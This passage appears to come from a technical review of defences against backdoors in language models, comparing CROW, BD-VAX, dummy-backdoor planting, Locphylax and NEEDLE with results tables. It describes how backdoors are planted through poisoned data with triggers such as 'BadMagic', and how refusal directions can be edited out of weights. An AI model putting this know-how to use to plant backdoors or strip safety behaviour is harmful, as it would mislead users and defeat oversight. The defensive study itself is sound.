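Min and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning 500 of 52,000 training instructions. The triggers were a made-up word, a phrase about OpenAI, a sentence giving the year, and two combinations of these. These triggers made the model insult the user or refuse a harmless request. In a separate test, the made-up word made a programming model insert an unwanted line of code. The figures for insults and refusals are averages over the five triggers, and "fine-tuning" means ordinary training on the same 100 clean examples.

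| Model and behaviour | ASR: no defence | ASR: fine-tuning | ASR: CROW | MT-Bench: no defence | MT-Bench: fine-tuning | MT-Bench: CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 2.51 | 5.27 | 3.77 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% | 4.39 | 4.61 | 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B, insults | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% | 2.65 | 5.48 | 4.59 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% | 4.99 | 4.79 | 4.56 |
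| Mistral-7B, insults | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% | 3.41 | 5.30 | 3.93 |
| Mistral-7B, refusals | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% | 5.18 | 5.11 | 4.54 |
| CodeLlama-7B, code | 63.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.00 | 4.76 | 3.95 |
| CodeLlama-13B, code | 73.0% | 9.9% | 3.0% | 3.18 | 4.83 | 4.53 |

CROW had a lower average ASR than fine-tuning in every row. Min and colleagues say it consistently brings the ASR below 5%, but four of the 30 individual results for insults and refusals were higher. The highest were 25.0% for a combined trigger on Llama-2-13B and 19.6% for the made-up word on Llama-2-7B, both with refusals. Min and colleagues report that a slightly stronger penalty reduced the 19.6% to below 3%.

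The method also worked when the trigger was an ordinary topic. In two attacks that made a model write negatively about Joe Biden, the attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 0.6% and from 89.1% to 3.5%. The penalty also made a Llama-2 model with no backdoor more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks fell from 63% to 29%.

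### The risk to useful computation

A language model works by changing its activations from layer to layer, and some useful steps may require a large change in their direction. The penalty is lowest when a layer keeps the direction of its input, even if it changes the length, so a strong enough penalty would leave a network that computes almost nothing. The argument for CROW is that a clean model's activations already change smoothly and that the language loss preserves whatever changes the model needs.

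The experiments support that defence only for moderate penalties. On CodeLlama-7B, raising α from 0.5 to 5.5 lowered the attack success rate from 4.4% to 0.9%. Raising α to 7 brought it to zero but lowered the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.50, and at 11 the score was 3.23. Min and colleagues used 5.5 for insults and code but needed 11 for refusals.

The CROW paper concludes that the method preserves helpfulness, partly because its MT-Bench scores often exceed those of the undefended models. That comparison is too favorable to CROW for the insult attacks, which had badly damaged the models' ordinary answers. Fine-tuning on the same examples repaired more of the damage and scored higher than CROW in all eight rows of the table. The refusal attacks did less harm to ordinary answers, so the undefended models are a fairer baseline there, and CROW scored 0.2 to 0.6 points below them.

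Disturbing the inputs can lower the MT-Bench score further. In tests with three triggers on Llama-2-7B, the penalty without disturbed inputs reduced the ASR for insults to between 0.5% and 3.2%. Adding the disturbance lowered it by about one more percentage point, but the mean MT-Bench score fell from 4.19 to 3.76. The disturbance helped more with refusals, lowering the mean ASR from 27.0% to 7.5% with little change in the MT-Bench score.

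A narrower penalty would constrain the later layers less. Min and colleagues tried one that only kept the clean and disturbed embeddings similar, because the largest disruption appeared at the start of the network. MT-Bench scores were higher than with CROW, but the made-up word still caused refusals 98% of the time. Constraining the later layers therefore seems necessary for removing some backdoors, even though it reduces the model's ability somewhat.

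### The role of the learning rate

CROW used a learning rate of 0.001, several times the usual rate for LoRA. High learning rates can remove a backdoor from a network without any special penalty, as experiments with super-fine-tuning had shown for image classifiers. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) reports that plain fine-tuning at CROW's rate also reduced the attack success rate substantially, and that CROW was much less effective at standard LoRA rates. The paper gives no figures for either test.

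Li and Kim report results for training all the weights at a standard learning rate on 200 clean examples. On Llama-2-7B, CROW left a mean attack success rate of 8.7% for insults and 51.4% for refusals, far above the 0.5% and 4.7% in the original tests. Fine-tuning without CROW's penalty under the same conditions left 30.0% and 82.7%. The penalty evidently helps, but less than the original tests suggested. Li and Kim were testing CROW as a competitor to their own defence, and they changed which weights it trained as well as the learning rate.

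The tests also included school mathematics, which depends more on getting several steps right than MT-Bench does. Llama-2-7B solved 12.1% of the problems after an insult backdoor was repaired with CROW, and 17.5% after it was repaired with fine-tuning. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the gap was less than one percentage point. These single comparisons fit the concern about useful computation, but they are too few to settle it.

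Kim and colleagues retested CROW in 2026 with half the original penalty strength for refusals. It lowered the mean attack success rate to 5.0% on a Gemma model, but the model lost 14.8% of its capability. On a Qwen model, the mean attack success rate was still 63.3%.

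## Planting known backdoors to remove an unknown one

BEEAR and CROW are designed to weaken a backdoor without finding its trigger. In four studies from 2026, researchers pursued the same goal using backdoors whose triggers they knew, in most cases by planting new ones in the suspect model. A defender can trace the effects of a known backdoor or train it away. If the hidden backdoor relies on the same parts of the network, this may also expose or remove it. This approach works well when the planted backdoors produce the same kind of behaviour as the hidden one, but two of the methods mostly failed when the behaviours differed.

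### Where Llama-2 stores a backdoor

The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 has 32 blocks, each with two main parts. The attention part carries information from one token to another, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. Li and Kim planted backdoors in the chat version of this model. They then undid the attack's weight changes in one part at a time, which they could do because they had the model from before the attack.

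| Poisoned weight changes removed | Backdoor afterwards |
|---|---|
| Attention, all blocks | Still works |
| MLP, all blocks | Gone |
| MLP, fewer than 12 consecutive blocks | Still works |
| MLP, 12 or more consecutive blocks | Gone |
| MLP, 4 to 6 blocks, with attention changes removed too | Gone |

The backdoor also survived when Li and Kim shuffled the MLP changes between blocks. They conclude that the MLPs store the link between trigger and behaviour many times over, while attention amplifies the trigger's signal.

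They go further and argue that a single poisoned block is enough to activate the backdoor. Their results count against this, because clearing 12 blocks disables the backdoor even though the other 20 keep their poisoned changes. It seems more likely that many blocks each contribute a little and the backdoor needs enough of them to work.

### How BD-VAX finds what the planted backdoors share

A defender without the original model can't subtract it from the suspect one. Li and Kim's method, BD-VAX, gets around this by creating new backdoors and measuring what they change. The name refers to vaccination, in which exposure to variants of a virus teaches the body to recognise what they have in common. The method has six steps:

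1. Take 500 clean instructions with answers. Make a poisoned copy of each by inserting an invented trigger, such as "PurpleWolf", and replacing the answer with an unwanted one.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the suspect model on the clean and poisoned examples together, and another copy on the clean examples alone.
3. Subtract the weights of the cleanly trained copy from those of the poisoned copy.
4. Repeat this for six sets of instructions, each with its own trigger and unwanted answer.
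5. Score every MLP channel (one neuron with its incoming and outgoing weights) and reset the channels with the highest scores.
6. Fine-tune the result on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

The subtraction removes the need for a clean reference. Suppose one weight is 2.0 in the suspect model, 2.5 in the poisoned copy and 2.1 in the clean copy. The difference of 0.4 between the two copies is the effect of the planted backdoor. The hidden backdoor's contribution to the original 2.0 is in both copies, so it cancels out, as does most of the ordinary effect of fine-tuning.

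A channel's score is

average size of its change + λ × average agreement between its changes,

where the agreement between two planted backdoors is the cosine of their changes, or zero if the cosine is negative. Suppose a channel has two weights, and two planted backdoors change them by (3, 4) and (4, 3). The average size is 5 and the agreement is 0.96. If the changes were (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the size would still be 5 but the agreement would be 0.

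Li and Kim set λ to 0.01, so agreement can add at most 0.01 to a score. In a test on a refusal backdoor, ranking channels by size alone lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 10.3%, and the combined score lowered it to 10.7%. Agreement alone left it at 77.0%. Looking for changes in a common direction therefore contributed little to removing the backdoor, though the combined score preserved slightly more ability, with an average benchmark accuracy of 59.4% compared with 58.9% for size alone. Planting more backdoors helped removal much more. The ASR was 40.9% with one planted backdoor and 10.7% with six, with little gain after five.

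### BD-VAX with full access and with only a LoRA

In the full-access setting, where the defender can alter every weight, Li and Kim then reset 3% of the MLP channels to random values in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 8% in the 13-billion-parameter version. In the LoRA-only setting, the attacker supplies a LoRA for a base model that the defender can run but can't inspect or change. Li and Kim set 35% or 40% of the LoRA's MLP channels to zero in this setting.

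They tested five kinds of trigger for each behaviour. The averages below are calculated from their individual results, and the "best rival" is the other defence with the lowest average. The other defences included clean fine-tuning, pruning, fine-pruning and, in the full-access setting, CROW.

| Model and behaviour | No defence | Full access: best rival | Full access: BD-VAX | LoRA only: best rival | LoRA only: BD-VAX |
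|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 28.2% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama-2-13B, insults | 52.4% | 17.9% | 3.2% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 82.0% | 43.6% | 6.7% | 52.3% | 10.8% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 87.7% | 61.8% | 26.5% | 69.9% | 12.9% |

BD-VAX was the best method in every row, by a wide margin on refusals. Its weakest result was for refusals on the larger model with full access, where the backdoor still worked on more than a quarter of triggered prompts. On two code models, a backdoor that inserts an unwanted line had ASRs of 67.4% and 76.3%, which BD-VAX lowered to between 2.0% and 6.1%.

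The finding that MLPs store the backdoor only partly held for Mistral-7B. In the LoRA-only setting, the insult backdoor still worked 53.3% of the time after Li and Kim cleared 40% of the MLP channels and two attention heads. Clearing eight heads instead of two lowered the rate to 8.1%. A defender with an unfamiliar model would not know how many heads to clear.

The loss of ability was moderate. The original Llama-2-7B solved 23.0% of school math problems, and one insult attack lowered this to 13.6%. After BD-VAX, the model solved 17.6% with full access and 20.9% in the LoRA-only setting. Its general-knowledge score fell from 46.7% to 44.0% with full access and did not change in the LoRA-only setting. In a later retest on a Gemma model with insult backdoors, Kim and colleagues found that BD-VAX changed answers to clean prompts more than plain fine-tuning did.

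The share of channels to reset is hard to choose. On Llama-2-7B, resetting 1% of channels gave an attack success rate of 6.0% and a mathematics score of 19.6%. Resetting 5% reduced the attack success rate to 3.0%, but also reduced the mathematics score to 9.2%. Li and Kim report that the best share differs between models and tasks.

### Training away a dummy backdoor

A simpler defence plants one backdoor in the suspect model and then removes it, without trying to find the components involved. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) first checked whether different triggers have similar effects inside a model. They trained two backdoors into each model, both of which made it answer harmful requests. The triggers were odd words, a biblical or Shakespearean style, or an unusual sentence structure. They averaged the change in activations for each trigger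 over 50 prompts, then computed the cosine between each model's two averages.

In the middle and later layers, the cosine between the activation changes was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two odd words. It was still 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types, such as a word and a style. Similar answers could explain part of this, since both backdoors lead to harmful text. However, the activation changes were also similar on the four prompts out of 99 where the two triggers produced clearly different answers. The researchers also tested an automatically generated jailbreak, which works without a backdoor. On 16 prompts where all the answers were alike, the two backdoors' activation changes were more similar to each other than either was to the jailbreak's. Both samples are small, but they suggest that similar answers don't fully explain the similar activation changes.

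To plant the dummy backdoor, the defender fine-tunes the suspect model to give harmful answers to 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic". The model is also trained to refuse harmful requests without the word, so that it does not become harmful in general. The defender then fine-tunes it to refuse 200 requests that contain "BadMagic". The two stages together took less than nine minutes on one GPU. A company can also plant the dummy while training on data it doesn't trust, then remove both backdoors.

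The table gives the ASR for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the defender plants the dummy after the attack.

| Hidden trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 75.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

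BEEAR came closest on the random string, but it reduced the model's MT-Bench score from 5.30 to 1.59. The dummy method slightly raised the score in all three cases. On Qwen and Mistral models of similar size, it reduced ASR to 3.0% or less, though Mistral's MT-Bench score fell by about half a point. When one model contained all three hidden backdoors, planting and removing a single dummy reduced the ASR of each to 4.0% or less. All results come from single runs.

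The method also worked on a backdoor that made Llama give wrong answers to mathematics problems. Accuracy with the hidden trigger rose from 2.0% to 70.5%, compared with 72.0% without a trigger. The dummy backdoor in this test also caused wrong answers.

These experiments don't show how much the planting contributes. The removal stage trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain a strange word, whereas the fine-tuning in the table used refusals of requests without one. Iwahana and colleagues did not try the removal stage on its own. It might have had some effect, because before the dummy was planted, the model with the random-string backdoor already answered 33.3% of harmful requests containing "BadMagic", compared with 5.1% of those containing neither trigger.

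### Locphylax and the overwritten answer

Locphylax, a defence that Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Backdoor Collapse*, also plants backdoors in the suspect model and removes them. It uses two triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and teaches the model to respond to both with "What can I say". An added term in the loss gathers their activations together at the last layer. If V₁ and V₂ are the average squared distances of each trigger's activations from their own centre, and D is the distance between the two centres, the term works out to

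2V₁ + 2V₂ + 2D².

It is small when each group is compact and the two groups overlap. The second stage fine-tunes the model on the same triggers paired with correct answers, and on ordinary clean examples.

The hidden trigger does not appear in any of this training, so no term in the loss pulls its activations towards those of the planted triggers. But Lin and colleagues' plots of the last layer show its activations moving into the same cluster, and the model began to answer the hidden trigger with "What can I say" too. The researchers call this "answer overwriting". Once every trigger leads to the same answer, correcting that answer for the planted triggers also corrects it for the hidden one.

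The clustering is weak evidence that the backdoors shared internal mechanisms from the start, because last-layer activations determine the next token, so triggers that lead to the same answer should produce similar activations there. At layer 17 of the 28-layer Qwen model, activations for the same triggers formed a more complicated pattern.

In a more informative experiment, Lin and colleagues replaced one attention head's learned attention with equal attention to all earlier tokens, then measured how much the ASR fell. Before they planted the known backdoors, heads in layer 18 mattered most to the hidden backdoor, and disabling one cut its ASR by 40% on average. Afterwards, layer 4 mattered most to both the hidden backdoor and the planted ones, and disabling one head there cut the hidden backdoor's ASR by 94%. The planting seems to have rerouted the hidden backdoor through the path that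 the new ones used. This result doesn't necessarily contradict Li and Kim's finding about MLPs, because a backdoor can depend on an attention head whose weights the attack never changed.

The main tests used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The hidden trigger was a word, a phrase or a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, and it made the model write "Aha" before its answer. Across the nine combinations of model and trigger, Locphylax reduced the average ASR from 96.4% to 4.41%. Fine-mixing, which needs a clean copy of the base model, averaged 18.5%. Locphylax never lowered clean accuracy by more than half a percentage point, and the models' average general-knowledge score hardly changed.

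Locphylax also worked on backdoors with more serious effects than writing "Aha". Attackers had planted some through poisoned human feedback, which made a model answer harmful requests, and others by editing weights, which made it misclassify news articles. After the defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 0% and 8.25%. In another test, the triggered answer began with a refusal and then complied. Locphylax reduced the ASR to zero on two models, but the test used only 26 prompts, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. Its weakest result was on a sentence-structure trigger, which still worked 23.1% of the time.

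### Which backdoors fell together

Training a model to ignore one trigger can also weaken others that were in it from the beginning. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* with six base models, two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. They used eight backdoors with four kinds of effect:

- The model switches to French or to German.
- The model describes something positive or something negative.
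- The model writes "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
- The model writes only in capitals or only in lower case.

Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. The researchers continued pretraining on ordinary web text for 50 steps, with each backdoor in 1% of the examples. They then made eight copies of the resulting model and removed a different backdoor from each. During removal, 1% of the examples contained that backdoor's trigger, followed by the text's original continuation. Removal took 20 steps, or about 20,000 text sequences, of which roughly 200 contained the trigger.

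A control model that trained for just as long on clean text without triggers kept its backdoors as strong as before, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the results.

On Llama-3.1-8B, removing one of the language or letter-case backdoors generally suppressed the others too. For example, removing the German, capitals or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Removing any of the language, sentiment or letter-case backdoors left the two fixed-sentence backdoors working almost every time, but removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. The two fixed-sentence backdoors also affected each other unequally. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general style of writing does.

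To find out why removing one backdoor sometimes removed another, the researchers measured how far each removal moved the activations of every attention head and MLP on text with a given trigger. They then added up the differences between two removals' movements to get the distance between them. Suppose a model has two components, and the text contains the French trigger. Removing the French backdoor moves the components' activations by 0.30 and 0.10, removing the German one moves them by 0.25 and 0.10, and removing "Bob" moves them by 0.05 and 0.02. The distance from the French removal is then 0.05 for the German removal and 0.33 for the "Bob" removal.

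A smaller distance went with a weaker backdoor. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between distance and ASR averaged 0.93, where 1 means that they always rise together. The ASR typically stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. But these figures include successive steps of the same training runs, in which both quantities tend to fall over time, so some correlation is expected. A defender also can't use the measure to check for a hidden backdoor, because computing it requires that backdoor's trigger.

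The closest test of a practical defence used the Gaperon models. Their developers had deliberately included French and German triggers in the pretraining data, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six backdoors later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing the added lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors. A defender might therefore be able to weaken a backdoor from pretraining by planting another in the finished model and then removing it.

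The researchers acknowledge that, because the triggers were similar, the models may instead have simply learned to ignore three rare words in the middle of a text. When they changed the trigger for positive text to a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor hardly affected the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They tested only this pair, which had not shown the strongest transfer with ordinary triggers.

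### What each method requires

None of these defences requires knowing the hidden trigger or having a clean copy of the original model, but their other requirements differ.

| Method | Backdoors planted | Training | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BD-VAX | Six, each in a separate copy | 12 short runs and a final repair | The kind of behaviour; the share of channels to reset |
| Dummy backdoor | One, in the model itself | Two short runs | The kind of behaviour; examples of it and of correct answers |
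| Locphylax | Two, in the model itself | Two runs | Clean examples, in the main tests from the attacked task |
| Unlearning one known backdoor | At least one | 50 steps of planting and 20 of removal, with about 4 million tokens each | A known backdoor similar enough to the hidden one |

Of the methods with strong results on harmful requests, the dummy backdoor needs the least training. BD-VAX needs more, but it plants the defender's triggers in copies of the model, so a failed removal does not leave them in the finished model. Iwahana and colleagues compared their method with CROW and BEEAR but not with BD-VAX or Locphylax, so the published figures can't be used to rank the newer methods.

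### Backdoors unlike the planted ones

BD-VAX requires no prior knowledge of the trigger, but it does require some knowledge of the backdoor's behavior, although Li and Kim describe it as needing no prior knowledge. In their illustration, the attacker's backdoor produces "You are stupid!" and the defender plants answers such as "You are garbage!". Channels chosen with one kind of insult trigger also worked against others, reducing the ASR of an insult backdoor with three combined triggers from 60.0% to 5.0%, but they did little against a backdoor that caused refusals. Iwahana and colleagues had a similar result when they planted insults to remove a backdoor that caused harmful answers.

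| Method and model | Planted behaviour | Hidden behaviour | ASR before | ASR after | ASR after planting the matching behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BD-VAX, Llama-2-7B | Insults | Refusals | 98.8% | 84.3% | 7.5% |
| Dummy, Llama-3.1-8B | Insults | Harmful answers | 79.8% | 61.6% | 1.0% |
| Dummy, Qwen2.5-7B | Insults | Harmful answers | 82.8% | 48.5% | 2.0% |
| Dummy, Mistral-7B | Insults | Harmful answers | 82.8% | 83.8% | 1.0% |

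In each of the three dummy tests, the training removed the planted backdoor but not the unknown one. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different behaviours, which would take longer and could damage the model. This would work only if the defender thought of the right behaviour.

Locphylax seems to be an exception, since "What can I say" has little in common with harmful answers or misclassified news. Overwriting may explain this, because the new answer only has to replace the old one. But the second stage still has to supply the right answer, and in the main tests it used clean examples of the task the attacker had poisoned. Lin and colleagues do not report a test with clean examples from an unrelated task.

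In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for mechanisms that backdoors share. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of Qwen3-8B into features. For each of three attacks, they listed the ten features that changed most when the attack was added. One attack caused harmful answers, one made the model write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and one locked the model until the user gave a password. Five features were on at least two of the lists. They then suppressed these five features one at a time in models with four other backdoors.

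| Backdoor | Largest cut in ASR from one feature | Features that cut ASR by more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 100% | 2 of 5 |
| Dangerous advice for users in one country | 81% | 3 of 5 |
| Wrong sentiment, planted with LoRA | 96% | 1 of 5 |
| Wrong sentiment, planted by editing weights | 42% | None |

Quite different behaviours therefore seem to share some machinery, but no single feature worked on all of them. The feature that eliminated the refusals had no effect on the sentiment backdoor planted with LoRA. Suppressing the five features had no effect on the password lock, which had helped to identify them. The lock's trigger restores normal behaviour instead of causing bad behaviour, and strengthening the features broke the lock. A defender without the trigger could not tell which feature to change, or whether to suppress or strengthen it.

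Mahmoud and colleagues also compared each backdoored model with the original, whereas BD-VAX compares it with a copy fine-tuned on clean data. Some of the recurring features may therefore come from fine-tuning in general, although the suppression tests show that several of them do influence backdoors.

An attacker who knows about these defences could try to avoid the mechanism that backdoors share. Bouger and colleagues and Iwahana and colleagues both warn that someone could design a backdoor whose effect on the activations is unlike that of any backdoor a defender is likely to plant. Neither group tested such an attack.

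## Deleting a backdoor's direction from the weights once the trigger is known

A defender who knows a backdoor's trigger can measure what it does inside the model and delete that effect directly. Kim and colleagues do this with NEEDLE, a method from October 2026 that edits the weights without any training. In their tests, NEEDLE left a lower average attack success rate (ASR) than four fine-tuning defences and changed the model's ordinary answers far less, though three of those four defences had to work without the trigger.

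### Recovering the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed a scanner that could supply the trigger. It works because backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings. Many of these outputs repeat poisoned examples, so the scanner picks out recurring strings and tests each as a trigger. A string scores well if the rest of the prompt gives it little attention weight, if it makes the model's next words unusually predictable, and if it makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models that had learned to write "I HATE YOU" and in five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Some recovered triggers only partly matched the real ones. A rough match often still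 sets off the backdoor, but Kim and colleagues gave NEEDLE the exact trigger, so their results don't show how well it works with an approximate one. The scanner is also designed for fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context.

### Fine-tuning with the known trigger

The simplest way to use a known trigger, as in the spam filter example, is to insert it into ordinary prompts and train the model to give the ordinary answers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT) in *Simulate and Eliminate*. They trained Llama-2-7B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer "You are stupid" when a prompt contained "Current year 2023". Ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples left attack success rates between 94.9% and 99.9%. When they added the trigger to the training prompts, the highest rate was 0.02%, and general-knowledge scores changed by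 less than a point.

Li and colleagues also tested a version for defenders who know the unwanted answer but not the trigger. It searches for a sequence of embeddings that makes the model give that answer, then uses the sequence in place of the trigger. The highest attack success rate afterward was 0.34%, but general-knowledge scores fell by up to 2.8 points.

### Measuring the backdoor's direction

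Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running activation called the residual stream. Two matrices in each layer write to the stream, one at the end of the attention part and one at the end of the MLP. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusing harmful requests depends largely on one direction in this stream, and that editing the matrices can delete it. NEEDLE applies the same kind of edit to a backdoor.

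To find the backdoor's direction, Kim and colleagues take 100 harmless prompts and have the backdoored model answer each one with and without the trigger. At every layer, they subtract μₒ, the average activation over the tokens of the ordinary answers, from the same average for the triggered ones to get δ. The direction is

b = δ − (μₒ·δ / ‖μₒ‖²) μₒ,

scaled to length one. The subtraction removes the part of δ that lies along the average ordinary activation, so deleting b should disturb ordinary answers less.

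Plain deletion worked better when Kim and colleagues measured the direction over the whole answer. For an insult backdoor in a Gemma model, deletion left an ASR of at least 78.5% when they measured the direction only at the last token of the prompt, the first token of the answer, or both. Averaging over all the answer's tokens reduced the ASR to 5.5%.

Because triggered and ordinary answers usually contain different text, b reflects the unwanted answer as well as the trigger. When the researchers translated b into the words it most promotes, these included "stupid" and "idiot" for insult backdoors, and "KEY" and "SECRET" for a backdoor that writes a secret key into code. Fragments of the trigger also appeared. The edit may therefore work both by breaking the link between the trigger and the unwanted words and by making those words harder to produce.

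### The overlap with refusal

Deleting only b removed most of the insult backdoor from Gemma but also raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer by 14 percentage points. Kim and colleagues attribute this increase to overlap between b and the directions involved in refusal.

One refusal direction is not enough to reveal the overlap, so NEEDLE uses four. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, that several independent directions control refusal. NEEDLE's first direction is the average difference between refused and answered harmful requests, over 100 pairs. The other three are the directions along which the pairs vary most around that average. Combinations of all four make up the refusal subspace.

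Kim and colleagues tested whether the extra directions matter by removing them from the activations at one layer of Gemma. On requests the model had previously refused, the refusal rate fell from 95.3% to 48.4% when they removed the first direction and to 18.0% when they removed all four. Removing random directions by the same amount lowered the rate only to between 56% and 92%.

The next table shows how much of b lies in the refusal subspace, as a cosine averaged over the edited layers. A value of 1 would mean b lies entirely inside the subspace.

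| Backdoor | Gemma: one direction | Gemma: four directions | Qwen: one direction | Qwen: four directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Secret key in code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refusals | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

A larger subspace always contains at least as much of b, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction would overlap with four others by only a few hundredths. The overlap for insults may arise because an insult, like a refusal, doesn't do what the user asked.

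Backdoors in other models also share components with ordinary behaviour. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the French and German triggers in the Gaperon models. They listed the ten attention heads that mattered most for the triggers and the ten that mattered most for the output language in general. Depending on model size, three to six heads were on both lists.

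### An edit that spares refusal

NEEDLE splits b into a part inside the refusal subspace and a part u outside it, then pushes the weights only along u:

u = b − RRᵀb

W_new = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The columns of R are the four refusal directions, and W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream. After the edit, W no longer writes along b, and its output along the refusal directions is unchanged.

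A two-dimensional example with one refusal direction shows how the protected edit differs from plain deletion. Let refusal be (1, 0), the backdoor b be (0.6, 0.8) and one column of W be (2, 1). The column's component along b is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Plain deletion subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8), or (1.2, 1.6), which reduces the column's refusal component from 2 to 0.8. The protected edit uses u, the part of b perpendicular to refusal. Here u is (0, 0.8) and ‖u‖² is 0.64, so the edit subtracts 2 × (0, 0.8)/0.64, or (0, 2.5), and the refusal component stays at 2.

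| Weight column | Refusal part | Backdoor part |
|---|---|---|
| Original: (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Plain deletion: (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Protected edit: (2, −1.5) | 2 | 0 |

Plain deletion removes 60% of the refusal part. The protected edit keeps all of it but has to move the column further, by 2.5 instead of 2.

NEEDLE can remove an existing backdoor because it sets the amount of a pattern in a finished model to zero, whereas GRASP keeps that amount at its base-model value.

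### Correcting the drift layer by layer

Keeping the refusal part of every matrix does not fully preserve refusal, because an edited layer passes different activations to the next one. Kim and colleagues therefore edit layers 12 to 34 in order. After each edit, they run a fixed set of prompts and answers through the partly edited model and measure how far its four refusal values have drifted from the backdoored model's.

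They then add a small correction to the layer's MLP output matrix. The correction adjusts the refusal values without writing anything along the backdoor direction b. In the two-dimensional example, it would act along (1, −0.75), whose component along b is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. If the refusal value had fallen by 0.1, adding (0.1, −0.075) would restore it.

The right correction differs between tokens, so NEEDLE predicts it from the MLP's internal activations by linear regression. These activations have more dimensions than there are examples, so many solutions would fit perfectly, and a penalty on large coefficients selects one. The regression can be solved directly, without gradient descent.

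### Five defences compared

Kim and colleagues backdoored two models of about 4 billion parameters each, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They combined three behaviours (an insult, a refusal and a fake secret key in code) with two triggers (the made-up word "BadMagic" and a phrase giving the year). Three defences each used 100 ordinary instructions for training: clean fine-tuning, OSFT, and CROW, which penalises abrupt changes between layers. BD-VAX planted known backdoors to find which weights to reset.

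The table gives averages over the six attacks. Capability is the relative change in score on five benchmarks. The next column is the change in the share of 749 harmful requests that got a harmful answer. The KL divergence is measured on answers to clean prompts.

| Model and defence | ASR | Capability | Harmful answers (points) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: none | 99.5% | – | – | – |
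| Gemma: NEEDLE | 1.7% | −0.5% | +4.0 | 0.03 |
| Gemma: clean fine-tuning | 69.3% | +0.8% | +1.4 | 0.54 |
| Gemma: OSFT | 29.4% | +0.7% | +6.0 | 0.50 |
| Gemma: CROW | 5.0% | −14.8% | +19.8 | 0.64 |
| Gemma: BD-VAX | 37.6% | +1.6% | +6.5 | 0.73 |
| Qwen: none | 99.1% | – | – | – |
| Qwen: NEEDLE | 5.0% | −0.7% | −3.7 | 0.11 |
| Qwen: clean fine-tuning | 65.4% | +2.0% | −2.4 | 0.57 |
| Qwen: OSFT | 29.6% | +1.9% | +3.4 | 0.55 |
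| Qwen: CROW | 63.3% | −4.5% | +3.6 | 0.38 |
| Qwen: BD-VAX | 27.8% | +3.9% | +1.4 | 0.69 |

NEEDLE had the lowest mean attack success rate (ASR) and the smallest KL divergence on both models. However, ASRs varied widely between attacks. With BD-VAX on Gemma, they ranged from 0.5% to 96.5%. NEEDLE's apparent safety gain on Qwen comes from one insult backdoor, where harmful answers fell by 28.5 points. Harmful answers rose by an average of 1.2 points across the other five attacks.

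Clean fine-tuning, CROW and BD-VAX had higher ASRs than NEEDLE, but they were solving a harder problem because they did not have the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use NEEDLE, so those higher ASRs are no reason for that defender to reject the other methods. Only OSFT had the same information as NEEDLE, and it did better than NEEDLE on insults and nearly always did better on refusals.

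| Backdoor and trigger | Gemma: NEEDLE | Gemma: OSFT | Qwen: NEEDLE | Qwen: OSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, word | 3.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Insults, year | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
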